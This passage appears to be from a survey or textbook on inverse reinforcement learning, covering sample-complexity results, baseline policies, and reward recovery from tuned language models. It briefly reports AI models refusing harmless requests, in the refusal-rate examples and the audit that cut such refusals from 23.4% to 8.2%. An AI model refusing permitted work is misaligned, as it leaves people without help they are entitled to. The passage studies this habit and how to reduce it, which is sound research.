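Here $d_h(s,a)$ is the probability of being in state $s$ and taking action $a$ at time step $h$. Suppose there are two rooms and one time step, and the evaluation policy is Alice's own. She is in the kitchen 90% of the time and in the study 10%, and always takes the same action in each room. A wandering robot is in the kitchen taking her kitchen action 45% of the time, and in the study taking her study action 1% of the time. Dividing Alice's probabilities by the robot's gives ratios of 2 and 10, which average 6. The coefficient for recordings of Alice herself is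 1, so matching the leading term of the bound takes about six times as many samples from the robot. If the robot never takes her action in the study, the ratio there is infinite and there is no guarantee.

The number of episodes in the guarantee grows at most as $H^4 S^2 C^\star/\epsilon^2$, and $H^4$ becomes $H^3$ when the learner is judged on Alice's own states. Zhao and colleagues prove a lower bound of order $H^2 S C^\star \min(S,A)/\epsilon^2$, so no algorithm can avoid the dependence on coverage in the worst case.

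Their standard applies to a rule for generating rewards. Every feasible reward is the value of the current state, minus the expected value of the next state, minus a penalty if Alice never takes the action. The values and penalties can be chosen freely, so the learner only has to estimate the rule that combines them. The estimate is good if, for every choice of values and penalties, the resulting reward gives the evaluation policy nearly the right value on average over the states it visits. The rewards can still be badly wrong in rooms that this policy never enters.

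A robot that plans with the learned reward could exploit such errors, so Zhao and colleagues also require that the learned reward never exceed the true one. They do this by subtracting a penalty roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of visits, so an action seen ten times has about ten times the penalty of one seen a thousand times. The robot's plan is nearly optimal if the learned reward is accurate on the states that a near-optimal policy visits. But the robot will also avoid unfamiliar rooms, and the final reward doesn't distinguish rooms Alice dislikes from rooms that rarely appear in the data.

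### When the data do not show where an action leads

Zhao and colleagues require Alice's policy to be optimal in every state. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *Offline Inverse RL*, consider this unrealistic for fixed data, because the data may not include her choices in most of the house. They require only that her policy earn the highest possible return from where she starts, so her choices in rooms she never reaches don't matter.

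The dynamics still matter in those rooms, because the learner has to know what Alice gave up by not going there. If the data never show where a door leads, no amount of the same data can identify the feasible set. Lazzati and colleagues replace the feasible set with two sets that the data can identify. The smaller contains the rewards that are feasible whatever the unseen dynamics are, and the larger contains those that are feasible under at least one possibility for the unseen dynamics. The true feasible set lies between the two, and they prove that no tighter pair of bounds can be learned from the same data.

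Suppose Alice walks from the hall to the kitchen and stops. We know from the data that another door leads to the bathroom, but nobody opened a third door, so it could lead to any room.

| Kitchen | Bathroom | Study | Cellar | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | 3 | 7 | Feasible wherever the third door leads |
| 5 | 4 | 3 | 7 | Feasible if it leads to the study, but not if it leads to the cellar |
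| 2 | 4 | 3 | 7 | Never feasible, because Alice could have gone to the bathroom |

The first reward is in both sets, the second is only in the larger one, and the third is in neither. A robot that needs to be certain that a reward fits Alice's behaviour can choose from the smaller set. A person who wants to know whether the data rule out a suspected motive should check the larger one.

For this, the learner needs enough of Alice's trajectories to see every state she visits, and enough trajectories from the sampling policy to estimate the dynamics. The number of Alice's trajectories follows the formula above and doesn't depend on $\epsilon$, while the number from the sampling policy grows as $1/\epsilon^2$. With finite data, the true set may not lie between the two estimated sets. Lazzati and colleagues give a second algorithm, PIRLO, which accounts for all the dynamics that are plausible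 given the data. With high probability, its smaller set contains only feasible rewards and its larger set contains all of them, but PIRLO needs more samples.

They also prove that data from a deterministic demonstrator alone cannot rule out any reward that depends only on the state. If Alice always takes the same action in each state and nobody else explores, the data contain no information about what other actions do. As far as the learner can tell, all actions in a given state could have the same effect. If they did, every policy would earn the same return under any given state-only reward, so Alice's would be optimal. The larger set therefore contains every state-only reward, even if her behaviour is recorded perfectly.

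Shah and colleagues avoided this problem by giving their algorithm the exact dynamics. Without them, an intact vase would be no evidence of care.

### Degrees of compatibility

Feasibility is all or nothing, which is part of the reason that the feasible set is so hard to estimate in large spaces. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, replace it with a matter of degree. They measure how far Alice's policy falls short of the best possible return under a given reward:

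$$J^*(r) - J^{\text{Alice}}(r).$$

If the shortfall is zero, the reward is feasible. Suppose Alice starts in the hall of the house with the cellar. The shortfall is 0 if the cellar is worth 0.5, 0.09 if it is worth 1.01, and 4.5 if it is worth 1.5. The feasible set excludes the last two rewards, although Alice's behaviour is almost optimal when the cellar is worth 1.01. Small errors in the data can move a reward into or out of the feasible set, but they change its shortfall only slightly.

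The learner's task is now to judge any reward that someone proposes. When it can explore the environment, the amount of data needed to estimate the dynamics grows as $H^3SA(S + \log(1/\delta))/\epsilon^2$, much as in Metelli and colleagues. The advantage appears when rewards and dynamics are linear in $d$ known features. The bound then becomes

$$\frac{H^5 d}{\epsilon^2}\left(d + \log\frac{1}{\delta}\right),$$

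which does not depend on the number of states. Lazzati and colleagues prove that the feasible set can't be learned efficiently even with this linear structure. Their result for fixed data covers only small, finite environments, and there the bound is inversely proportional to the probability of the rarest combination in the data.

A low shortfall is meaningful only relative to the size of the reward. Dividing a reward by 100 also divides the shortfall by 100, and a reward of zero gives a shortfall of zero whatever Alice does.

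### What each count guarantees

The theorems differ in their units as well as their standards. A query returns one transition, while an episode contains $H$ of them. The table omits constants and, in some rows, logarithmic factors.

| Work | Data | Standard | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kamoutsi and colleagues | Random pairs of states and actions | Alice is nearly optimal for one learned cost | $(1/\epsilon)^d$ pairs, for $d$ dimensions |
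| Komanduru and Honorio | Sampled transitions, with her policy known | Alice is optimal for one learned reward | $n^2 \log(nk)/\beta^2$ samples |
| Metelli and colleagues | Queries anywhere | Every feasible reward is accurate everywhere | $H^3SA(\log(1/\delta)+S)/\epsilon^2$ queries |
| Zhao and colleagues | Fixed episodes, with evidence of her choices | Rewards are accurate where an evaluation policy goes, and never too high | $H^4S^2C^\star/\epsilon^2$ episodes |
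| *Offline Inverse RL* | Fixed trajectories from Alice and a sampling policy | The smaller and larger sets are accurate, mainly where the sampling policy goes | $H^3Z(\log(1/\delta)+S)\log(1/\delta)/\epsilon^2$ trajectories |
| *Reward Compatibility* | Exploration of a finite environment | Alice's shortfall is accurate for any proposed reward | $H^3SA(S+\log(1/\delta))/\epsilon^2$ samples |

In the fifth row, $Z$ is the number of combinations of state, action and time step that the sampling policy can reach. None of these standards requires the learner to find Alice's actual reward.

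### Faster rates for a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator

In most of these results, making the answer ten times as accurate takes a hundred times as much data. If Alice is Boltzmann-rational and the robot only has to do well in her own house, ten times as much can be enough. Let $\pi$ be her policy and $\hat\pi$ the robot's. If returns include the entropy bonus, with a weight of 1, the robot's shortfall is exactly

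$$V^*(r) - V^{\hat\pi}(r) = \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\hat\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)\big)\right].$$

For small errors in the probabilities, the KL divergence is proportional to the square of the error. The error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of observations, so the divergence is inversely proportional to the number of observations. When Alice has two actions and the learner has seen her choose $n$ times in a state, the average divergence there is about $1/(2n)$, which is 0.01 for 50 choices and 0.001 for 500.

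The learner can use the log-policy reward for this, so it doesn't need the dynamics. Coverage still matters because the expectation is over the states the robot visits. If the robot enters a room where the learner has seen Alice only twice, the divergence there may be large.

The reward estimate improves more slowly than the robot's behaviour. After 1,000 observed choices, the logarithm of an 80% probability has a standard error of about 0.016, but for a 1% probability it is about 0.3. If Alice never takes an action in the sample, its estimated probability is zero and the logarithm is minus infinity. The robot may still behave almost perfectly in her house, where it rarely needs that action, but the same action might be essential in a house with different dynamics.

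### Planning less far ahead when data are scarce

With few demonstrations, a learner may do better if it assumes that Alice is more short-sighted than she is. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2023), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, fit rewards using a discount $\hat\gamma$ below the true one, $\gamma_0$. They bound the resulting loss in value by

$$\frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\hat\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\log\frac{S\,|\Pi_{\hat\gamma}|}{2\delta}} \;+\; \frac{\gamma_0 - \hat\gamma}{(1-\gamma_0)(1-\hat\gamma)}\,R_{\max}.$$

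$N$ is the number of Alice's choices in the data, $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward and $|\Pi_{\hat\gamma}|$ is the number of policies that some candidate reward makes optimal at discount $\hat\gamma$. With a longer horizon, more policies can be optimal, so a small sample is more likely to fit a wrong one, which raises the first term. A shorter horizon raises the second term, because the robot neglects distant rewards that Alice cares about. An intermediate horizon may be the best compromise.

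Whether a longer horizon allows more policies depends on the candidate rewards. Xu and colleagues count only one possible policy at a discount of zero, which is correct if all the candidate rewards agree on the immediately best action in each state. But if the reward can be any function of the state and action, every deterministic policy is already optimal for some reward at a discount of zero, so a longer horizon adds no policies. The bound is also very loose. With a true discount of 0.99, a learning discount of 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the second term alone is 90, while the largest possible return is 100.

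The experiments are better evidence. Xu and colleagues used four kinds of gridworld, including one with 100 states and 4 goals and another with 225 states and 6 goals. They fitted rewards with Ng and Russell's linear programme and with maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, then counted the states in which the learned policy differed from the expert's. The true discount factor was 0.99, but a lower value gave fewer errors with both methods at every amount of data they tried. For the linear programme, the best discount factor fell sharply as they first added data, then rose gradually as they added more.

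The learner can choose the discount without knowing the true reward. Xu and colleagues fitted a reward to 80% of the expert's choices at each of 20 discounts, then kept the discount that best predicted the other 20%. The resulting policies were nearly as good as the best ones learnable from the same data.

This meets the standard of producing the same behaviour only if the robot keeps using the discount the learner chose. A reward fitted with a discount of 0.8 may need a large bonus halfway to a distant goal, because the goal's discounted value is too small to explain Alice's route. A robot planning with the same reward at 0.99 might stop at the bonus and never reach the goal.

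## The baseline policy against which a reward is measured

Every night someone fills a tin with seven plain biscuits, two chocolate and one ginger, and every morning Alice takes one. Over many mornings she takes a plain one 70% of the time, a chocolate one 20% and a ginger one 10%. She would get the same percentages by reaching in without looking, so her choices are no evidence of any preference. Her choice doesn't affect what happens later, so a learner can set the discount to zero and infer a reward for each kind of biscuit directly. If it doesn't account for what was in the tin, plain biscuits will appear to be her favourite.

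To tell these cases apart, the learner needs a baseline policy $q$, which gives the probability of each action when rewards play no part. The model is that Alice starts from this default and shifts towards actions with high rewards:

$$\pi(a) = \frac{q(a)\, e^{r(a)}}{\sum_b q(b)\, e^{r(b)}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad r(a) = \ln\frac{\pi(a)}{q(a)} + \text{constant}.$$

The Boltzmann-rational model in the earlier sections is the special case in which every action is equally likely by default.

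| Assumed default | Choice of constant | Plain | Chocolate | Ginger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Ginger is worth 0 | 1.95 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Equal | The average is 0 | 1.07 | −0.19 | −0.88 |
| 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | Ginger is worth 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9, 0.05, 0.05 | Ginger is worth 0 | −0.94 | 0.69 | 0 |

The rewards in the first two rows differ by 0.88 for every biscuit, so they describe the same preferences with different zero points. The third row describes someone who doesn't care which biscuit she gets. In the last row, Alice likes plain biscuits least, although she still eats them most often because the tin contains little else.

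Alice's record of choices fits all four rows equally well. To tell them apart, the learner would have to look in the tin or see how her choices change when its contents change. If the tin held equal numbers of each kind, Alice would take each kind a third of the time if she reached in without looking, but she would take plain biscuits more often if she preferred them.

The same problem arises when choices have later consequences. In the soft Bellman equations, replacing a uniform default policy with $q(a \mid s)$ has the same effect as adding $\ln q(a \mid s)$ to the reward, so a learner that wrongly assumes a uniform default will mistake Alice's habits for her goals.

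### Staying close to the default

Boularias, Kober and Peters (2011), in *Relative Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, build the baseline policy into the method. They look for a distribution $P$ over trajectories that matches the demonstrator's feature counts but otherwise stays as close as possible to $Q$, the distribution that the baseline policy produces. Let $f_i(\tau)$ be the discounted total of feature $i$ along trajectory $\tau$, and $\hat f_i$ its average over the demonstrations. The problem is

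$$\min_P \sum_\tau P(\tau) \ln\frac{P(\tau)}{Q(\tau)} \qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \Big|\sum_\tau P(\tau) f_i(\tau) - \hat f_i\Big| \le \epsilon_i \text{ for every } i.$$

The tolerance $\epsilon_i$ allows for error in feature counts estimated from only a few demonstrations. It is proportional to the inverse square root of the number of demonstrations.

To solve the problem, Boularias and colleagues attach a multiplier $\theta_i$ to each feature constraint and set the derivative with respect to $P(\tau)$ to zero. This gives

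$$\ln\frac{P(\tau)}{Q(\tau)} - \sum_i \theta_i f_i(\tau) + \text{constant} = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad P(\tau \mid \theta) = \frac{1}{Z(\theta)}\, Q(\tau) \exp\Big(\sum_i \theta_i f_i(\tau)\Big),$$

where $Z(\theta)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Each trajectory's probability is its baseline probability times the exponential of its reward, and the multipliers are the reward weights. If the baseline's feature counts are already within the tolerances, then $P = Q$ solves the problem and every weight is zero, as for the Alice who reaches into the tin without looking.

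The learner finds the weights by climbing the gradient

$$\hat f_i - \sum_\tau P(\tau \mid \theta) f_i(\tau) - \epsilon_i\, \mathrm{sign}(\theta_i).$$

The first two terms are the familiar difference between the demonstrator's feature counts and the model's. The last pulls each weight towards zero.

The sum over trajectories is too large to compute, and it depends on the dynamics, which the learner may not know. Boularias and colleagues therefore estimate it from trajectories that a separate sampling policy $b$ produces. Each sampled trajectory gets an importance weight, which corrects for how much more or less likely it is under $P$ than under the sampling policy:

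$$w(\tau) = \prod_t \frac{q(a_t \mid s_t)}{b(a_t \mid s_t)} \exp\Big(\sum_i \theta_i f_i(\tau)\Big), \qquad \sum_\tau P(\tau \mid \theta) f_i(\tau) \approx \frac{\sum_{\text{samples}} w(\tau) f_i(\tau)}{\sum_{\text{samples}} w(\tau)}.$$

In the biscuit tin example, suppose the default probabilities are 0.7 for plain, 0.2 for chocolate and 0.1 for ginger, but the learner samples the three kinds equally often. The first factor is then 2.1 for plain, 0.6 for chocolate and 0.3 for ginger.

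The transition probabilities cancel out of the weights because an action taken in a given state has the same outcome probabilities whichever policy chose it. The learner therefore needs recorded trajectories but no model of the environment. However, like the older maximum entropy method, this method makes lucky transitions too probable.

### Ten demonstrations on a racetrack and a grid

Boularias and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated racetrack with 5,100 states, each a position and a velocity. The car responds to the controls 90% of the time at low speed and 20% of the time at high speed. The true reward is 5 for reaching the finish line and −1 for driving off the track. The learner had ten demonstrations of 40 steps each, plus trajectories from a sampling policy that chose actions uniformly at random.

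They compared it with maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which used the random trajectories to estimate the dynamics. They evaluated each reward by computing its best policy under the true dynamics, so that a poor planning algorithm couldn't distort the comparison. Both methods recovered a reward close to the true one, and both policies were nearly optimal. However, the dynamics were easy to estimate because the maximum entropy method was given the possible transitions between states and had to estimate only the probability that the controls would work. A simpler method, which copied the demonstrator's actions from the nearest demonstrated states, needed about 100 demonstrations to become optimal.

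The second test was a 50×50 gridworld in which moves succeed 70% of the time. The goal in one corner gives a reward of 1, and a random third of the other squares give a reward of −1. Each run starts on a random square, so the random trajectories covered the grid thinly and the dynamics estimated from them were poor. With ten demonstrations of 100 steps, the model-based method did not recover the goal's high reward, and its policy's average reward was about zero. Relative entropy IRL recovered a reward similar to the true one using only ten random trajectories.

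Ten trajectories of 100 steps can visit at most 1,000 of the 2,500 squares, so thorough exploration can't explain this result. The demonstrations may have been easy to distinguish from the random walks, because demonstrations reach the goal and random walks seldom do.

The method also worked on a task with hard-to-model dynamics, swinging a ball on a string into a cup. It learned a reward from ten recorded human successes and 290 hand-written features, one of which was whether the ball was in the cup. This reward produced a 100% success rate in simulation after 1,000 sampled trajectories.

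### When a few samples carry all the weight

Importance weights are products over time steps, so small differences between policies compound. Suppose the baseline policy goes left 60% of the time and the sampling policy 50%. Each step then multiplies a trajectory's weight by 1.2 if it goes left and 0.8 otherwise. These weights alone, before rewards are included, reduce a standard measure of effective sample size by about 4% per step. A thousand trajectories are equivalent to about 208 equally weighted ones after 40 steps, and only 20 after 100.

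Rewards can make the weights far more uneven. Suppose the baseline and sampling policies are the same, and one trajectory in 10,000 reaches a goal with a current reward of 10. Since $e^{10}$ is about 22,000, the model's policy should reach the goal 69% of the time. A learner with 100 samples will almost certainly have none that reach the goal, so it will estimate 0%. If one sample does reach it, the estimate jumps to 99.6%.

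The first error is more damaging. Alice's demonstrations reach the goal every time and the model seems never to reach it, so the learner raises the reward for the goal. The samples still contain no successes, so the estimate stays at zero and the learner raises the reward again. *A Connection between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (2016) explains that, in general, the estimate can have very high variance if the sampling distribution misses trajectories that the current reward makes probable.

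### Letting the sampling policy follow the reward

Guided cost learning (Finn, Levine and Abbeel, 2016) improves the sampling policy while it learns a cost, which is the reward with its sign reversed. The robot runs its current policy and adds the trajectories to its samples. The learner updates the cost using all the samples so far, then improves the policy slightly for the new cost, and the robot runs it again. The best sampling distribution is proportional to the exponential of the reward. For the true reward, this is the demonstrator's distribution in the model, so the sampling policy gradually comes to resemble the demonstrator.

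The samples in each update also include some demonstrations. Finn and colleagues found that without them, the objective often grew without limit when batches were small. In the example with the rare goal, the learner could use 50 demonstrations, which all reach the goal, and 50 samples, which don't. If the probability of each trajectory under this mixture is known, the weights give the correct estimate of 69%. In practice the demonstrator's probabilities are unknown, so Finn and colleagues approximate them by fitting a Gaussian to the demonstrations.

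Guided cost learning uses a baseline that treats all trajectories as equally likely, and its importance weights remove the influence of whichever policy supplied the samples. Some earlier methods omitted the weights, which in effect makes the sampling policy the baseline. The learner then infers how Alice differs from the robot's current policy, and that comparison changes every time the robot improves. Finn and colleagues found that learners without the weights failed to recover good costs.

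"Guided Cost Learning" compared its method with relative entropy IRL and another method that also samples from a fixed policy, using simulated navigation, reaching and peg insertion. Giving the fixed samplers more trajectories generally didn't help, because the new ones came from the same distribution. The paper also tested guided cost learning on a real two-armed robot, with 25 to 30 human demonstrations per task. A hand-written cost for placing a dish in a rack made the robot use so much force that it cracked a plate.

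| Task | Relative entropy IRL | Guided cost learning, policy trained with the cost | Guided cost learning, new policy trained on the finished cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placing a dish in a rack | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Pouring almonds into a cup | 10% | 84.7% | 34% |

Relative entropy IRL was at some disadvantage here because Boularias and colleagues designed it for rewards that are linear in hand-written features, and Finn and colleagues extended it to train a neural network on positions, velocities and, for pouring, learned visual features. The two methods used similar numbers of samples.

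The fall from 84.7% to 34% shows that the pouring cost was useful mainly while it was still changing. The policy in the middle column was trained with the cup in its new position while the learner adjusted the cost accordingly. The finished cost explained the demonstrations only near the trajectories that the sampling policy had visited, so it worked poorly for training a new policy. Finn and colleagues suggest keeping the policy and discarding the cost in such cases, which means giving up on recovering the reward.

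### Choosing the zero point in every state

Adding a constant to the reward for every biscuit is harmless. When choices have later consequences, the learner can add a different shaping term in each state, and an arbitrary choice can lead a robot badly astray in a house with different dynamics. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* describes a method called GenPQR that lets the user make this choice explicitly. The user picks a distribution over actions $\mu(a \mid s)$ and fixes the average reward under it:

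$$\sum_a \mu(a \mid s)\, r(s,a) = g(s) \quad\text{for every state } s.$$

Every reward that fits a Boltzmann-rational Alice is the log-policy reward plus shaping by some function $c(s)$. Substituting this into the condition gives

$$c(s) = g(s) - \sum_a \mu(a \mid s) \ln \pi(a \mid s) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \mu}[c(s')].$$

This is an ordinary linear Bellman equation for the value of following $\mu$. It has exactly one bounded solution when the discount is below 1, so exactly one reward meets the condition. The paper's main theorem puts the result in terms of action values:

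$$Q(s,a) = \ln \pi(a \mid s) - g(s) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\sum_{a'} \mu(a' \mid s')\, Q(s',a')\Big],$$

$$r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \sum_{a'} \mu(a' \mid s)\, Q(s,a') + g(s).$$

The theorem requires Alice to take every action with positive probability. For the biscuits, $\gamma = 0$ and $Q$ is the logarithm of her choice probabilities. Putting all of $\mu$ on ginger and setting $g = 0$ gives the first row of the table, and spreading $\mu$ equally gives the second.

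The choice of $\mu$ only selects a reward from the feasible set, which depends on the baseline policy. GenPQR assumes a uniform baseline policy whatever $\mu$ is, so no choice of $\mu$ would show that Alice had reached into the tin without looking.

The simplest choice is an anchor action, whose reward is already known. Economists often use "do nothing" and set its reward to zero. This can be a strong assumption. In the two-room example, Alice leaves A 80% of the time and stays in B 80% of the time, with a discount of 0.9. If the learner assumes that staying is worth zero in both rooms, the only reward that fits is 13.86 for moving from A to B and −13.86 for moving back. In the rewired house, where the two actions swap effects, a robot with this reward would settle in A and choose "move" forever, even if Alice wants to be in B. If the learner knew that staying was worth 0 in A and 1.54 in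 B, the same equations would recover her true state-only reward exactly.

In practice, the learner trains a classifier to predict Alice's action in each state, which gives $\ln \pi$. It then estimates $Q$ by repeated regression, each time using its latest estimate for the value of the next state. Errors in both steps affect the estimated reward, and the bound on the total error includes the square root of the largest ratio $\mu(a \mid s)/\pi(a \mid s)$. This factor is about 3.2 if the anchor is ginger, which Alice takes only 10% of the time, and about 1.2 if it is plain biscuits. A common action is a better anchor than a rare one if its reward is equally well known.

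The experiments use a simulated environment with continuous states, five actions and an anchor action whose true reward is zero. The paper compares GenPQR with DeepPQR, an earlier method that learns the value of the anchor action only from the times the demonstrator took it. Both methods start from the same policy estimate, and the last two columns give the mean squared error of the reward over 100 runs.

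| Ten-step trajectories | Times the demonstrator took the anchor action | DeepPQR | GenPQR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 311 | 2.60 | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 1,559 | 1.48 | 0.76 |
| 2,500 | 6,280 | 0.70 | 0.60 |

GenPQR's advantage is largest when examples of the anchor action are scarce, because it learns from transitions under every action. With 40 actions instead of five, DeepPQR's error exceeded 4 while GenPQR's stayed below 0.5. In a separate comparison with 1,000 trajectories, the log-policy reward had an error of 3.40, while GenPQR had an error of 0.63 using the same policy estimate. The assumption about the anchor action was true by design in all these tests, so they don't show what happens when it is false.

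A second dataset can replace the assumption. Suppose the first dataset records what Alice did, and the second records how well things turned out in each state but not which action she took. If she behaved the same way in both, the average outcome in a state estimates her average reward there, so the learner can set $\mu = \pi$ and use that average as $g$. With 20 actions and 5,000 trajectories of outcomes, this gave an error of 0.21, compared with 0.44 for GenPQR with an anchor action. With 100 trajectories of outcomes, the two were about equally accurate.

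### The log-ratio reward in language models

A language model's reply to a prompt can be treated as a single choice, like a biscuit from the tin. The prompt is the state and the whole reply is the action. Developers often tune a model to earn a high reward $r(x,y)$ for reply $y$ to prompt $x$, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model $\pi_0$. The penalty is $\beta$ times the KL divergence between the two models. The best tuned model is

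$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad r(x,y) = \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} + \beta \ln Z(x).$$

The baseline policy here is the starting model, which is part of the training objective rather than a guess about the demonstrator. The last term depends only on the prompt. As *GIFT* (2025) explains, nobody can compute this term directly, but it cancels when comparing two replies to the same prompt. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses this cancellation to train a model on people's choices between replies without a separate reward model. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) derives the same result for diffusion models.

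Suppose the starting model refuses a certain request 2% of the time and the tuned model refuses it 20% of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, refusing has a reward 0.25 higher than complying, even though the tuned model still usually complies. We can't tell from the log-ratio whether refusing this request has a higher reward than refusing a different one, because the reward for each prompt includes its own unknown constant.

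The formula can be applied to any two models, even if neither started from the other. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) used it to compare Google's Gemma 2 with Meta's Llama 3. They asked what, in one word, is the greatest thing ever, and scored every token (a word or part of a word). The raw log-ratio was a poor guide because it exaggerated differences between the models on tokens that neither would ever choose. A token that rises from one chance in a trillion to one in a billion has a log-ratio of 6.9, compared with 1.6 for a token that rises from 10% to 50%.

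Christian and colleagues therefore multiplied each log-ratio by the token's average probability under the two models. "Freedom" then had the highest score for the change from a small Gemma model to a small Llama model, and "Love" had the second lowest, above only a formatting mark. "Freedom" beat "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models. The weighted score is useful for finding differences in behaviour, but it is not the reward in the formula, so tuning Gemma on it would not generally reproduce Llama.

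The starting model can also influence a reward meant to represent people's preferences. Christian and colleagues examined ten leading reward models, language models trained to score replies. Those built on Llama gave relatively high ranks to words about individual achievement, and those built on Gemma to words about relationships. In one case, the same developer had trained a Llama-based model and a Gemma-based model on the same preference data.

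### Why the wording of a reply matters

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, found a more basic weakness in the log-ratio. They trained language models to prefer four ways of agreeing with a statement over four ways of disagreeing, then tested them on paraphrases of these replies. The log-ratio ranked the original replies perfectly but got about 2% of the paraphrased pairs right, when guessing would get 50%. A conventional reward model, which adds a scoring layer to the same kind of language model, got all the paraphrased pairs right.

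This happens because the log-ratio depends on the probability of particular tokens. Training that makes one way of agreeing more probable can make another less probable, even though they mean the same thing. The scoring layer works from the model's internal representation of the whole reply, which is similar for replies with similar meanings. When Razin and colleagues trained on general chat and tested on mathematics and code, however, the log-ratio did about as well as the scoring layer or better.

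They also showed that a reply can have a high reward and still be extremely rare. They trained a model to recognise routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. The log-ratio was higher for the correct route in 99.3% of new pairs, but the model could not produce a single correct route. A reply can be a thousand times more likely under the trained model than under the baseline policy and still be very unlikely.

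### Recovering rewards from the replies alone

An auditor may be able to sample replies from both models without seeing their probabilities. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, train a separate network $R$ to pick out the tuned model's reply from a set that also contains four replies by the starting model. The network assigns each reply the probability

$$\frac{\exp R(x,y_i)}{\sum_j \exp R(x,y_j)}.$$

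The correct probability is proportional to $\pi(y_i \mid x)/\pi_0(y_i \mid x)$, so the best possible $R$ is the log of this ratio plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. Because $R$ is a separate network, Beigi and colleagues can also split its score into features and inspect them.

They tuned Llama-2-7B on five known reward models and tried to recover each one. The rank correlation between the recovered and true rewards was between 0.81 and 0.89, and the two agreed on 84% to 88% of comparisons between replies. Increasing the data from 5,000 to 50,000 pairs of replies raised the correlation from 0.79 to 0.89, with little improvement after that. New models trained on the recovered rewards were nearly as good as the originals, with GPT-4 preferring their replies 46% to 49% of the time. DPO copied the tuned model slightly better but doesn't produce a separate reward to inspect.

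Beigi and colleagues then looked for features that reward bad habits, such as padding a reply or refusing a harmless request. Penalising these features cut refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%, without making the model more willing to answer harmful ones. Finding the features takes roughly 100 to 500 examples of the habit, so the method is less useful for habits nobody has anticipated.

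A single recovered reward doesn't show how many others would fit. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) recovered rewards from two small language models that they had tuned to be less toxic. The best rewards separated toxic from non-toxic text with 84% and 89% accuracy. However, eight versions of the smaller model's reward performed about equally well while assigning very different scores, with some mainly rewarding harmless text and others mainly punishing toxic text. When the original tuning had gone badly, the smaller model's recovered reward was no better than guessing.

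Those accuracies are weaker evidence of reward recovery than they seem. Joselowitz and colleagues paired non-toxic replies from the tuned model with toxic replies from the starting model, so how they selected the data already revealed which difference the learner should find.

Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, estimate a distribution over rewards instead of a single one. They assume that the reward is linear in features of the reply, start with a Gaussian prior, and update it with successive batches of paired replies. The distribution narrowed as they added data but stayed wide enough on unfamiliar prompts to flag them as unreliable. Tuning the starting model on the average recovered reward reduced toxicity about as much as tuning it on the true reward. But their approximation treats the uncertainties in the feature weights as independent. If two features usually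 occur together, the data may determine only the sum of their weights, and the approximation can then understate the uncertainty in each weight.

Beigi et al. and Bou et al. both tested their rewards by tuning the same starting model again. A different starting model could respond very differently to the same reward. In the earlier example, a reward difference of 0.25 raised the refusal rate from 2% to 20%. With the same $\beta$, it would raise another model's refusal rate from 30% to 84%.

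## Demonstrators who are mistaken, suboptimal or many

The learner must assume not only a baseline policy but also how competently Alice pursues her rewards. Suppose she always takes the long way to the kitchen because she wrongly believes that the short way is locked. A learner that assumes she knows the short way is open will conclude that she prefers the long way.

### Which errors the reward survives

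*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) works out which errors each common behavioural model is robust to. The learner has unlimited data and finds a reward that explains the observed policy under its assumed behavioural model, but the demonstrator follows a different model. The table shows when the learned reward still meets two of the standards for reward recovery.

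| Model the learner assumes | Same optimal policies | Same ranking of all policies |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann-rational, with ordinary optimal values | If every action has some probability and the best ones are the most frequent | If only the temperature is wrong |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple condition | If only the weight on entropy is wrong |
| Optimal | Not with any error | Not even if the model is right |

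The temperature sets how reliably the demonstrator picks the better action, so assuming the wrong temperature only rescales the inferred weights. The scale matters if a robot adds the inferred reward to a specified one, as RLSP does. If Alice is twice as reliable as the learner assumes, the preferences inferred from her past behavior will get twice the weight they should have relative to her instructions.

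Suppose Alice picks the better of two actions 95% of the time in the hall but only 60% of the time in the kitchen, where she is distracted. A learner that assumes the Boltzmann model in the first row still recovers the right optimal policies, but it may rank poor policies wrongly.

None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount or wrong dynamics. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, proved that a small error in either can make the learned reward far from correct, although they had presumed in 2022 that it would be nearly correct. They measure the distance between two rewards after removing differences, such as shaping and scale, that don't affect the ranking of policies. The distance is 0 if the rankings agree, 1 if they are opposite, and close to 0.5 for almost all pairs of rewards. With any error in the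 discount or the dynamics, however small, the learned reward can be about 0.5 or more from the true one.

For example, Alice can walk straight home or stop at a shop on the way. The learner assumes a discount of 0.90, but hers is 0.89. Because of shaping, the learner can't rule out a reward with an extra 900 for walking to the shop and an extra −1,000 for walking home from it. These cancel at 0.90, but a robot that plans at 0.89 gains 10 by going through the shop, which may be enough to send it there on every trip. If the extra rewards were 0.9 and −1, the gain would be only 0.01, so the damage depends on how much shaping the learned reward contains.

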